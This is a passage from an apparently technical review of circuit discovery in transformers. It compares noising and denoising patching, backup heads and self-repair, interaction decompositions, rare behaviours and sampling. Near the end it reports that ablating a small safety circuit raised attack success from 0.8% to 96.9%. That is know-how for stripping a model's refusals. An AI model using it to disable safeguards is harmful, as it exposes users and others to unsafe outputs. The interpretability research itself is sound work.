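The four-edge model is a counterexample to their claim that any circuit can be written as a combination of these three gates. Edges $B$ and $C$ act only through their product, and patching both changes nothing. But noising and denoising both give each edge a score of size 4, so a ranking by absolute value would put both edges in both circuits and label them ADDER. The two-edge removal test would catch this mistake.

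Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that, on a given pair of prompts, the noising score equals the denoising score plus an interaction term. This term measures how much a component's effect depends on whether the rest of the model runs on the clean or the corrupted prompt. It is $-3$ for each redundant edge in the table, $+3$ for each edge of the joint pair, and 0 for the additive pair.

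In a smooth model, the interaction term is

$$\delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B,$$

where $\delta_M$ is how far corruption moves the component, $\delta_B$ is how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and $\bar{H}$ is the average curvature of the metric in between. A small corruption therefore produces little interaction. For attention heads in GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between noising and denoising scores was 0.996 on subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ by one word. It was 0.919 on IOI when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but only 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. A researcher who finds that both directions agree may just have chosen very similar prompts.

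On IOI with unrelated names, noising and denoising each missed important heads. The strongest name mover, a head that copies the right name to the output, ranked first under denoising with a score of 2.575 but twelfth under noising with a score of 0.294. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers ranked 4–12 under denoising and 15–128 under noising. Denoising missed most of the nine heads that detect the repeated name or pass on its position. All nine were in the top 26 under noising, but only one was under denoising. The corrupted prompt contains no repeated name, so the later heads that would use this information have nothing to apply it to.

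### Backup heads and self-repair

The first study of the IOI circuit found its backup heads, which compensate when the name movers are removed, by ablating whole groups of heads. No single-head test had revealed them. Later work called this compensation self-repair. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributed 39% of the self-repair on IOI to two heads that normally suppress the right name. Removing the name movers makes these two heads attend less to names, so they suppress the right name less, while the backup heads attend more to names and copy them. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. The model compensated for the loss of many later-layer heads, but imperfectly, so ablating one still had a small, noticeable effect. Real redundancy may therefore shrink a score without making it exactly zero.

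*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the backups in the IOI circuit mask the effect of removing other components. Removing the three main name movers lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing them together with eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

Their method looks for heads that become more important after a chosen set is removed. For each candidate, they measure how much ablating it changes the model's output distribution, once with the name movers present and once without them, and rank the candidates by the increase. They prove that no score from the intact model can always separate a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant component, because the two can have identical activations, gradients and single-ablation effects. The next table shows the chance that each method ranks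 a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head:

| Method | State of the model | Chance of ranking a backup higher |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | Intact | 0.581 |
| Single ablation | Intact | 0.603 |
| AtP\* | Intact | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Increase in ablation effect | Both | 0.941 |
| Increase in AtP\* score | Both | 0.938 |

EAP-IG did barely better than chance, even though it finds both edges of the idealised redundant pair. The last row is encouraging because AtP\* estimates effects from gradients, so measuring only the intact model was the main obstacle, not the gradient approximation. Removing other sets of three heads, chosen to cause about as much damage as removing the name movers, gave only 0.40, so the result depends on removing the right heads. The method's main limitation is that someone must already know which set of heads the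 backups compensate for.

The backups also don't all behave alike. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backups most similar to name movers had about the same effect with or without the name movers. Another backup's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were removed, and one switched from hurting performance by 0.36 to helping by 0.24. The two studies may disagree partly because Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the logit difference after patching in corrupted values, while Gong and colleagues measured changes to the whole output distribution.

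The most recent account disputes that backups are dormant at all. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements are true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carry just over half of the effect. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons gradually from their clean value towards their value on the opposite statement, and measured the contribution of other units along the way. It followed a line:

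$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 at the clean value and $-1$ at the opposite value, and "own" is what the unit contributes when the main neurons carry no signal about the answer. A unit with negative $\gamma$ is a counterweight, meaning it opposes the main neurons in proportion to their signal. Removing the signal also removes the opposition, which looks like repair. Of the 81 units that the main neurons could influence, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. On IOI in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads tested followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

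This matters for aggregation because a counterweight usually has a negative score in the intact model, so ranking by absolute value can find it. Its score, own $+\ \gamma$, is zero only if the two parts cancel. No aggregation rule would detect a dormant backup. However, Ahmad and colleagues studied only one kind of question besides IOI, and they chose units whose output weights favour or suppress words related to truth. The gradual response that Gong and colleagues saw as they removed more name movers is consistent with either account.

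The choice of metric can also make heads with additive effects look redundant. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied how vision-language models choose between what an image shows and what they already know. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating 21 heads together changed some of the answers, but in 85.5% of these examples, ablating any one head alone did not. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%. Ablating individual heads still reduced the logit margin by 0.2 to 1.7 points, so their effects may add up until they cross the threshold for changing the answer. A circuit finder could detect such heads one at a time by measuring the margin, but not by counting changed answers.

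### Writing interactions as separate terms

The simplest measure of interaction between two edges, used in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), is the effect of patching both minus the sum of their separate effects. Under noising, it is $+3$ for the redundant pair, $-3$ for the pair that the model needs jointly, and 0 for the additive pair. These signs are the reverse of those in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' term for a single component. A negative value doesn't prove that two signals meet in an AND gate, because it also occurs when one edge feeds the other. Patching either edge then breaks the same path, and patching both does no further damage.

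MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, in *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, extend this idea to any number of inputs. Their generalised Wick product decomposition (GWPD) writes a model's output on one prompt as an average plus a term for each input and each combination of inputs. For two inputs with values $x_0$ and $y_0$, the joint term is what remains after subtracting the average output and the separate contributions. If the function is the product $xy$, this is

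$$(x_0 - \mathbb{E}[x])(y_0 - \mathbb{E}[y]) - \mathrm{Cov}(x, y)$$

In the four-edge model, $B$ and $C$ are independent and average to zero, so their joint term is $2BC$, which is $+2$ or $-2$ on every prompt. In the model that replaces them with $D$ and $E$, the joint term is zero. The decomposition therefore distinguishes the two models, even though their score tables are identical.

The companion decomposition, GCPD, averages interactions over the dataset, and here signs can cancel again. Its two-input term is

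$$K_f(X, Y) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)}[f] - \mathbb{E}_X\mathbb{E}_Y[f],$$

the average output on real combinations of inputs minus the average when the inputs are drawn separately. For $B$ and $C$ this is zero, although they interact on every prompt. If $Y$ stands for everything except one edge, $K_f$ is exactly that edge's signed mean with random donors. So someone who wants to find all the interacting pairs has to take absolute values or squares of the joint terms before averaging, just as with single edges.

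Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, show that many such methods differ in only two choices. The first is whether to replace missing values with a fixed baseline, draws from the dataset, or draws conditioned on the values still present. The second is how much of the interactions between inputs to include in an input's score. For edges, denoising adds an edge when all the others are absent, noising removes it when all the others are present, and a Shapley value averages the edge's effect over these two cases and those in between. In the redundant pair, each edge scores 3 under denoising, 0 under noising and 1.5 under Shapley. These scores measure different things, so papers that report only one should identify it.

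A complete table of pair scores can still miss a mechanism. If the metric is the product of three independent signs, one for each edge, no edge or pair affects its average, but the three edges together determine it completely. Each edge has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 1. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for signed pair scores. In their three-input example, some standard scores are zero for every pair, while others spread the three-way effect over the pairs and falsely indicate pair interactions.

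Another method measures how much each component helps in every possible context, and records redundancy and synergy separately. It was tested on all 1,024 subsets of ten IOI heads. One head that detects repeated names was partly interchangeable with an induction head, which continues repeated patterns. Their redundancy was 0.226, with no synergy. Pairs of name movers were mixed, with an average redundancy of 0.165 and an average synergy of 0.272. Each measure takes the largest value over all contexts, so a pair can score on both if the two heads replace each other in one context and work only together in another. A single AND or OR label would not show both relationships.

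### Looking for a few large interactions

Testing every subset is only possible for a handful of components. *SPEX* (2025) assumes that only a few interactions are large. It runs the model under many masks and uses a Fourier transform to write the output as a sum of terms that switch sign with the mask. These terms are uncorrelated when each component is independently on half the time, so the squared coefficient of each non-constant term is its contribution to the output's variance. For the redundant pair, the two single-edge coefficients and the joint coefficient all have size 3/4, and each accounts for a third of the variance. The joint coefficient has the opposite sign for the pair that the model needs jointly, which distinguishes the two cases.

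*SPEX* prefers these terms to simple differences between patched runs because they don't amplify noise. A five-way difference combines 32 outputs, and if each has an independent error of the same size, the result's error is about 5.7 times that of a single output.

*SPEX* needs about 20,000 runs to find interactions among up to five of 100 inputs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many. It uses the fact that when an interaction is large, some of its parts usually have large effects too, as in the redundant pair. It trains gradient-boosted trees, a set of small decision trees that correct one another's errors, to predict the model's output from the mask, then extracts the interactions from the trees. This works less well when an interaction's parts have no effects of their own, as with $B$ and $C$. With half-on masks, their joint term has a variance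 of 4, but a tree's first split gains nothing by using either one.

Butler and colleagues applied the method to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, three layers at a time, using accuracy on history questions as the metric. They then used the estimated effects to choose which heads to keep. For every number of heads they tested, keeping these heads gave higher accuracy on new questions than keeping those chosen by a linear model or the best of 5,000 random selections. Interactions accounted for more of the variation in later layers, especially interactions within a layer. Heads in the same layer don't feed one another, so the interactions within a layer can't be explained by two heads being steps on a single path. But accuracy only changes when an answer crosses a threshold, which could create some of the interactions.

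*Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) tested methods on an artificial system of 64 components, planted with two separate effects, one pure interaction and one redundant pair. Patching components one at a time missed both pairs, as did every gradient method without pair terms. A sparse regression that included pairs recovered all four terms from 64 to 72 joint measurements, far fewer than the 2,016 possible pairs. The number of measurements may not carry over from this artificial system to a transformer.

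Benchmarks built from small compiled transformers cannot replace tests on trained models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 of these transformers and found practically no interaction between any component and the rest of the model in 99 of them, so a method that ignores interactions could do very well on such a benchmark and still fail on a trained model such as GPT-2.

### Choosing edges as a set

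Some algorithms test each edge in the context of earlier decisions instead of using a fixed ranking. ACDC, which prunes edges one at a time, removes whichever edge of the redundant pair it tests first, then keeps the other because it has become essential. Edge pruning, which learns a mask for all the edges at once, also tends to keep only one of the pair because it has to limit the circuit's size. Both methods do better than a noising score, which finds neither edge, but their choice between the two is arbitrary.

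This helps to explain why repeated searches return different circuits. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds, and compared noising with a search that combined noising and denoising. For IOI circuits of 5,000 edges, two circuits that ACDC found by noising differed in 127 more edges, on average, than two found by the combined search. The gap was about 510 edges for edge pruning but only 14.5 for EAP, which tends to miss both edges of a redundant pair, so its circuits seldom differ in which one they include.

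Measuring faithfulness doesn't reveal the missing edge, because a circuit with only one edge of the redundant pair already reproduces the metric. Chen and colleagues found that the combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising ones, but that removing a combined circuit from the full model did more damage. Gong and colleagues used a related test that compares how the circuit and the full model respond to losing the name movers. Adding the eight heads that their method ranked highest reduced the gap from 0.47 to 0.24.

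Testing in context can also miss edges that should be removed together. On a prompt where $R$ is inactive, ACDC would keep $B$ and $C$ in the four-edge model even though removing both changes nothing, because it removes one edge at a time and never tests removing both.

The effect of an ablation depends on context in real circuits too. On IOI, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the heads outside the published circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated. Because the effect changes sign, no single score for these heads can predict it in both cases.

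Set-based searches take much more compute than gradients, so *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* combines the two. It uses attribution patching to select a promising part of the graph, then applies edge pruning to that part. This was 46% faster than the baseline algorithms with no loss of faithfulness. On IOI, it also kept the S-inhibition heads, which work together with other heads. Attribution patching alone removes them from very small circuits. But the second stage can't restore an edge that the first has removed. Selecting edges that score highly under either noising or denoising would make the first stage less likely to discard redundant pairs, and with EAP it would take only one more backward pass per prompt pair.

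### Finding an edge's partners

A total index larger than the first-order index shows that an edge interacts with something, but not with what. Suppose a model has two redundant pairs:

$$Y = 3\max(D_1, D_2) + 3\max(D_3, D_4)$$

With half-on masks, every edge has a first-order index of 1/6 and a total index of 1/3. All eight numbers would be unchanged if $D_1$ were paired with $D_3$ instead, and $D_2$ with $D_4$, because the total index adds up every interaction that involves an edge without recording which edges it interacts with. Fumagalli and colleagues describe the superset measure, which keeps this information by adding the variance of every term that contains a chosen pair. Divided by the total variance, it is 1/6 for each true pair in this example and zero for the other four pairs.

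The difficulty is the number of pairs, which grows with the square of the number of components:

| Graph | Components | Pairs | Joint patches for 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads in GPT-2 small | 144 | 10,296 | 10.3 million |
| Largest test graph in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* | 1,520 edges | 1.15 million | 1.15 billion |
| All edges in GPT-2 small | 32,491 edges | 528 million | 528 billion |

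Patching every pair of heads is therefore practical in a small model, but patching every pair of edges isn't. GPT-2 small also has about 5.7 trillion groups of three edges. Sparse estimators would need fewer runs. Butler and colleagues' formula for choosing the number of masks would give between 1 and 4 million for each prompt in this graph. But they tested inputs with at most a few hundred parts, and nobody knows whether the formula would hold for 32,491 edges.

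Starting with a short list is more realistic. If a researcher selects 100 edges whose noising and denoising scores disagree, testing all 4,950 pairs on 1,000 prompts takes about 5 million passes. This finds only pairs in which both edges are on the list. To search more widely, the researcher could remove each of the 100 edges in turn and recompute the gradient scores of all the others, as Gong and colleagues did with AtP\* after removing the name movers. With EAP, at three passes per prompt pair, this would take about 300,000 passes and give estimates for more than 3 million pairs. The researcher could then check the pairs with the largest changes by patching both edges exactly.

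## Behaviours that occur on few prompts

A circuit finder can also miss an edge that works alone and always helps, if the behaviour it supports is rare. In the four-edge model, $R$ has the largest effect of any edge on a single prompt, but its scores over a dataset depend on how often it is active:

| How often $R$ is active | Signed mean | Mean square | Share of variance | Chance that 1,000 random prompts include no active case |
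|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 10 | 64.3% | Practically 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 16.5% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 2.0% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.2% | 90.5% |

The middle columns show a weighting problem that more data wouldn't fix, since they already assume exact scores and unlimited prompts. Squaring the scores helps only a little. $R$ must be active on more than 20% of prompts to outrank $A$ on mean absolute score, and on more than 4% to outrank it on mean square.

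The last column shows a sampling problem, which needs a different remedy. Ranking edges by their largest score would put $R$ first however rare the behaviour is, provided the dataset contains a case of it. But 90% of random datasets of 1,000 prompts would contain no case of a behaviour that occurs on 1 in 10,000 prompts. A million prompts would contain about 100 cases, but $R$'s signed mean would still be about 0.001.

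A low weight can be correct, because a rare behaviour contributes little to average performance. But the behaviour's frequency depends on the dataset and can change. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that a deployed model may process far more inputs than it saw in training, and that people trying to break its safeguards can make rare inputs common.

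### Power means

A power mean has an adjustable exponent $\rho$ that controls how much a few large scores count:

$$P_\rho = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |s_e(x_i)|^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

With $\rho = 1$ the power mean is the mean absolute score, and with $\rho = 2$ it gives the same ranking as the mean square. As $\rho$ grows, it approaches the edge's largest absolute score. Exponents below 1 favour edges that have some effect on many prompts. For example, suppose one edge scores 1 on each of four prompts and another scores 4 on one prompt and 0 on the other three. Both have a power mean of 1 when $\rho = 1$. The second edge's power mean drops to 0.25 with $\rho = 1/2$ and rises to 2 with $\rho = 2$, while the first edge's stays at 1.

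| Exponent | $A$ | $B$ or $C$ | $R$, active on 1 in 100 | $R$, active on 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 4 | 0.001 | 0.0000001 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| Largest score | 2 | 4 | 10 | 10 |

The exponent must reach about 2.9 for $R$ to overtake $A$ if $R$ is active on 1 prompt in 100, and about 5.7 if $R$ is active on 1 in 10,000. No single exponent therefore suits every frequency, and choosing one means deciding how rare a behaviour can be before it may be left out of the circuit.

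The software released with *Circuit-Diff* in September 2026 includes a rule of this kind. The method edits one fact in a model, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and looks for features whose role changes. To combine several phrasings of the same fact, the software:

1. adds up each feature's scores over all token positions in a prompt;
2. divides the total by the prompt's median, so that a prompt on which everything changes a lot doesn't dominate;
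3. discards any feature that moves in both directions across the prompts;
4. takes a power mean, with an exponent of 1/2 to reward breadth or 2 to reward peaks.

In the four-edge model, the third step would discard $B$ and $C$ but keep $R$, whose scores are never negative. Even the peak setting would then rank $R$ below $A$ if the behaviour occurred on 1 in 100 prompts. This low ranking matters less for the intended use, because a feature that represents a fact should respond to most phrasings of it. *Circuit-Diff* does not test the rule.

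A feature that ranks highly in many cases can also be misleading. One feature ranked near the top for 12 of 25 edits to different facts, but the text that activated it had no clear theme. It probably responded to the editing procedure rather than to any of the facts.

### Explaining why the output crosses a threshold

Reliability engineers study events such as a structure failing or a river flooding. Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021), in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, note that standard sensitivity indices mostly describe the central part of the output's distribution, so they may give little information about such events.

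*Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures* (Raguet and Marrel, 2018) introduced the term "target sensitivity analysis" for methods that find which inputs determine whether the event happens. The simplest version replaces the output $Y$ with an indicator that is 1 if $Y$ exceeds a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise, then computes Sobol indices for the indicator.

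In the four-edge model, the metric is at most 3 when $R$ is inactive and at least 7 when $R$ is active, so with a threshold of 5 the indicator equals $R$. $R$'s index is then 1 and every other edge's index is 0, whether $R$ is active on one prompt in ten or one in a million, which removes the weighting problem.

Patching can measure the total index here as well. When a patch moves the metric across the threshold, the squared change in the indicator is 1, and otherwise it is 0. Jansen's formula then becomes

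$$T_e = \frac{\Pr(\text{a random donor's value moves } Y \text{ across } t)}{2\,p_t(1-p_t)},$$

where $p_t$ is the share of prompts above the threshold. If $R$ is active on 1% of prompts, a random donor changes it 1.98% of the time, and every change crosses the threshold. The denominator is also 0.0198, so the index is 1. EAP can't estimate this index by differentiating the indicator, which is flat everywhere except at the jump.

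The result depends heavily on the threshold. These are the total indices when $R$ is active on 1% of prompts:

| Threshold | Prompts above it | $A$ | $B$ or $C$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.75% | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 1% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.25% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

Many ordinary prompts exceed a threshold of 2, so $R$ becomes unimportant again. The metric exceeds 12 only if $R$ is active and both $A$ and $BC$ are $+1$, so all four edges matter. $R$'s first-order index is then only 0.25, because $R$ can't produce the event alone. Total indices are therefore safer for events that need several conditions at once. Setting the threshold where the behaviour changes, such as where the model switches from refusing to complying, also makes more sense than using an arbitrary percentile.

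Estimating these indices can take many model runs. *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012) used 600,000 points in an example with four inputs and a failure probability of about 1.4%. The estimates of the total indices were precise, but those of some small first-order indices were still noisy.

Another formula for the first-order index, given in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, needs no patching:

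$$S_i = \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}\,\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{f(x_i \mid Y > t)}{f(x_i)}\right)$$

The ratio compares how common a value of input $i$ is among critical prompts with how common it is overall. With a threshold of 5, $R = 1$ is 100 times as common among critical prompts as in the whole dataset, and $R = 0$ never occurs among them. The variance of the ratio is 99 and the factor in front of it is 1/99, so the index is again 1.

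According to *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples* (2023), estimates like this take almost no extra computation once critical cases are available. But the approach gives total indices only when there are few inputs, and it requires estimating probability densities, which is hard for an edge that carries a vector of hundreds of numbers.

Dependence between edges causes the same problem here as for ordinary Sobol indices. Il Idrissi and colleagues addressed it by using Shapley values to divide the indicator's variance among the inputs. Earlier methods for estimating these target Shapley effects typically handled fewer than ten inputs, and *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* extends them to larger problems. A circuit graph with 32,491 edges is far larger than the problems these methods were designed for.

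### Looking only at the critical prompts

Conditional sensitivity analysis, the companion method, measures what makes the output vary within the critical region. With a threshold of 5, $R$ is 1 on every critical prompt, so its index is zero. The remaining variance is 5. $A$ accounts for a fraction 0.2 of it, and the interaction of $B$ and $C$ for the other 0.8. These edges affect how strong the rare behaviour is, but they don't trigger it.

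If a dataset contains only prompts that show a rare behaviour, and the replacement values come from other prompts in that dataset, patching $R$ changes nothing and the circuit leaves out the edge that causes the behaviour. Taking the replacement values from corrupted prompts without the behaviour avoids this problem.

The two analyses can also rank the same inputs in opposite orders. Raguet and Marrel took the smaller of two numbers as the output, one drawn from a standard normal distribution and the other uniformly between 0 and 1. The critical region was the top tenth of outputs, those above 0.62. The normal variable mattered more overall and in determining whether the output reached the critical region. Inside the region, the uniform variable mattered more, because it couldn't exceed 1 and so was more often the smaller of the two.

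A hard threshold discards information when few prompts cross it. Raguet and Marrel therefore also gave partial weight to outputs just below the threshold. This often made the estimates more stable, but one of the smoothed target measures reproduced the importance scores for the whole distribution. They tested only critical regions containing 10% of the outputs and left rarer events for later work.

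### Comparing whole distributions

Variance describes only one aspect of a distribution, so a measure that compares whole distributions might seem better at detecting rare behaviour. The best known is Borgonovo's delta, which *Comparison of global sensitivity analysis methods for a fire spread model* (2024) writes as

$$\delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{X_i}\!\left[\int \left|f_Y(y) - f_{Y \mid X_i}(y)\right| dy\right].$$

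Delta measures how much the output's distribution changes, on average, when input $i$ becomes known. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is zero only if the output is independent of that input. Taking the logarithm of the output leaves delta unchanged but can substantially change the interpretation of Sobol indices (*A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, 2025). Delta would therefore be the same whether a circuit's metric was the probability of the right answer or the logarithm of that probability.

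But delta still averages over the input's values, so it doesn't solve the weighting problem. The PAWN index, also covered in the fire-spread comparison, instead takes the largest gap between two cumulative distributions for each value of the input. It then summarises these gaps by their mean, median or maximum. For the four-edge model with $R$ active on 1% of prompts, the results are:

| Edge | First-order Sobol index | Delta | PAWN, mean | PAWN, maximum |
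|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 0.167 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $B$ or $C$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $R$ | 0.165 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

Delta ranks $R$ much lower than the Sobol index does, because it doesn't measure how far $R$ moves the output. Only the maximum version of PAWN ranks $R$ first, because it ignores how often each value occurs. All four measures miss $B$ and $C$, because knowing either one alone doesn't change the distribution of the output.

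Delta can also be computed for groups of edges, and for $B$ and $C$ together it is 0.5. But *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) explains that such measures have no decomposition like the one for variance, which makes their interaction terms hard to interpret. *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent and reliability-oriented sensitivity measures* (Derennes, Morio and Simatos, 2019) adapted this kind of measure to failure events. For circuits, a rare edge would stand out mainly because of the threshold or the maximum, rather than because whole distributions are compared.

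### Finding enough prompts

None of these measures can score an edge that is never active in the sample. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* gives the rule of thumb that estimating a probability of $10^{-r}$ to within 10% takes about $10^{r+2}$ random samples. A behaviour that occurs on 1 in 10,000 prompts would therefore need about a million prompts.

If the metric shows whether the behaviour occurred, the researcher can find the hundred or so active prompts with one forward pass per prompt, then compute edge scores only for those and a sample of the rest.

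Stratified sampling draws a fixed number of prompts from each group, for example 500 with the behaviour and 500 without. If the behaviour has frequency $r$ and an edge's mean scores in the two groups are $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$, its dataset-level mean is

$$\mu = r\mu_1 + (1-r)\mu_0.$$

If the behaviour occurs on 1 in 10,000 prompts, this gives $R$ the correct signed mean of $0.0001 \times 10 = 0.001$. Without the weights, the balanced sample would give a signed mean of 5, and $R$ would account for 83% of the variance. Those numbers are useful for studying the mechanism, but they describe a dataset in which half the prompts show the behaviour, not the original dataset.

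Importance sampling covers cases where the prompts don't fall into ready-made groups. The researcher draws prompts from a new distribution $q$ that makes the behaviour more common than it is under the original distribution $p$, and weights each score to compensate:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[s_e(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,s_e(x)\right]$$

Suppose $q$ makes $R$ active on half the prompts instead of one in 10,000. An active prompt then has a weight of 0.0002 and an inactive one a weight of about 2. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of $R$'s mean falls from about three times the mean to 3% of it. However, the estimate for $A$ becomes less precise. $A$ scores 2 on every prompt, so ordinary sampling gives its mean exactly, but the varying weights introduce a standard error of 3%. Stratified sampling would give both means exactly here.

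Wu and Hilton tested importance sampling on much rarer events. They estimated how often small transformers, with one to four layers, would choose a particular next token on random inputs. The true probabilities, which they measured by running the models on about 4.3 billion inputs, ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 model calls, too few for random sampling to find most of the events.

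Both importance-sampling methods beat the methods that extrapolated from ordinary activations. One used gradients to adjust each input token separately and did better on smaller models. The other changed inputs step by step in a random walk, which let it find combinations of tokens, and did better on larger models.

For the rarest tokens, these searches often find no examples and return an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, avoid this by searching the model's final activations instead of its inputs. Their method splits a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, a 1 in 10,000 chance can be split into four successive chances of 1 in 10. When over- and underestimates counted about equally, the method outperformed the strongest earlier activation-based method on two of three models and nearly tied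 on the third. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate.

Importance sampling has an advantage for circuit discovery because it produces actual prompts, on which a researcher can compute edge scores. A search over final activations can estimate how often a behaviour occurs, but it doesn't show what the earlier edges carried.

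### Circuits for refusals and other safety behaviours

Recent work on safety circuits mostly avoids the frequency problem by collecting prompts that call for the behaviour. *SafeSeek* (2026) uses optimisation to find the parts of a model responsible for safe responses. The resulting circuit contained 3.03% of the attention heads and 0.79% of the neurons. Removing it raised the success rate of attacks from 0.8% to 96.9%, while the model kept 92.1% of its general capabilities. An average over ordinary prompts would probably understate the importance of these components, since the model does most other tasks fairly well without them.

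*Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) looks for circuits behind behaviours that a model learned in fine-tuning, such as refusal. It pairs each prompt that elicits the behaviour with a control, the same prompt without the part that elicits it. Each unit's score reflects how much of the difference in behaviour between the two prompts it accounts for. Pairing prompts this way ensures that the behaviour is common in the dataset and that the comparison includes what triggers it.

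Both approaches need someone to know about the behaviour in advance. They can't discover a rare behaviour that nobody has thought to look for.

### Outliers and noise

A rule that can find $R$ from a few large scores can also promote an edge that has a few large errors. Suppose an idle edge's gradient estimate is zero on most prompts but wrong by 20 on one prompt in a thousand. With $R$ active on one prompt in a hundred, their power means are:

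| Exponent | Idle edge | $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

An exponent of 4 puts $R$ above $A$, but it puts the idle edge above both. Campolongo and colleagues preferred absolute values to squares for this reason. Small, frequent errors are less of a problem. The normally distributed errors that earlier put an idle edge above $R$ on mean absolute score give that edge a power mean of only 0.66 at an exponent of 4.

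Exact patching can remove the gradient errors. A researcher could take the 1,000 edges with the highest peak scores and patch each one on the ten prompts where it scored highest, which takes about 10,000 patched runs. This would confirm real effects, but it would also confirm effects caused by a typo or a badly matched pair of prompts.

Testing on new prompts helps with those accidents. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* uses one set of prompts to score units and another to decide which ones belong in the circuit, by testing progressively longer portions of the ranking. A unit that ranked highly because of one strange prompt is unlikely to help on the new ones. If the behaviour is rare, the new prompts must also include examples of it, or $R$ would fail the test too.

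Another safeguard is to measure how much scores change when nothing relevant has changed. *Circuit-Diff* does this with prompts about facts that a model edit shouldn't affect. Before this check, 94.4% of the features in the edited model's graph counted as new, and 27.2% of those in the original graph counted as lost. Keeping only features whose change exceeded the 99th percentile of changes on the unrelated prompts reduced these figures to 14.0% and 3.2%. The equivalent for edges would be to corrupt a detail irrelevant to the behaviour and use the resulting scores as a noise floor.

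Target sensitivity analysis limits the influence of outliers in a different way, because a very large change in the metric counts no more than one that just crosses the threshold. But if a dataset contains only ten critical prompts, a single mislabelled one still makes up a tenth of the evidence. When an edge's rank depends on one prompt, the researcher needs to find or write more prompts like it before deciding whether the edge belongs in the circuit.

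## How reliable the scores are with a limited number of prompts

The toy models' scores are exact, and their averages assume unlimited prompts. In practice, researchers often have gradient estimates on a thousand prompts or fewer, and three kinds of variation get mixed together in the results. The estimated score of an edge on prompt $x$ is

$$\hat{s}_e(x) = \mu_e + d_e(x) + b_e + \varepsilon_e(x)$$

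Here $\mu_e$ is the edge's true mean effect, and $d_e(x)$ is how far its real effect on this prompt lies from that mean. The approximation error consists of $b_e$, the method's average error on this edge, and $\varepsilon_e(x)$, the part that changes from prompt to prompt.

Averaging over $N$ independent prompts estimates $\mu_e + b_e$ with sampling variance $\mathrm{Var}(d_e + \varepsilon_e)/N$. More prompts reduce the sampling error but not $b_e$. Exact patching removes both $b_e$ and $\varepsilon_e$, so running it on the same prompts as the gradient method separates real differences between prompts from approximation error. Running the gradient method twice would not, because it makes the same error each time.

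### How many prompts an average needs

The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation of an edge's scores divided by the size of their mean. The relative standard error of the mean is $\mathrm{CV}/\sqrt{N}$, so getting it down to 10% takes $100 \times \mathrm{CV}^2$ prompts:

| Edge | CV | Prompts for a 10% relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation half the mean | 0.5 | 25 |
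| Standard deviation equal to the mean | 1 | 100 |
| $R$, active on 1 prompt in 100 | 9.95 | 9,900 |
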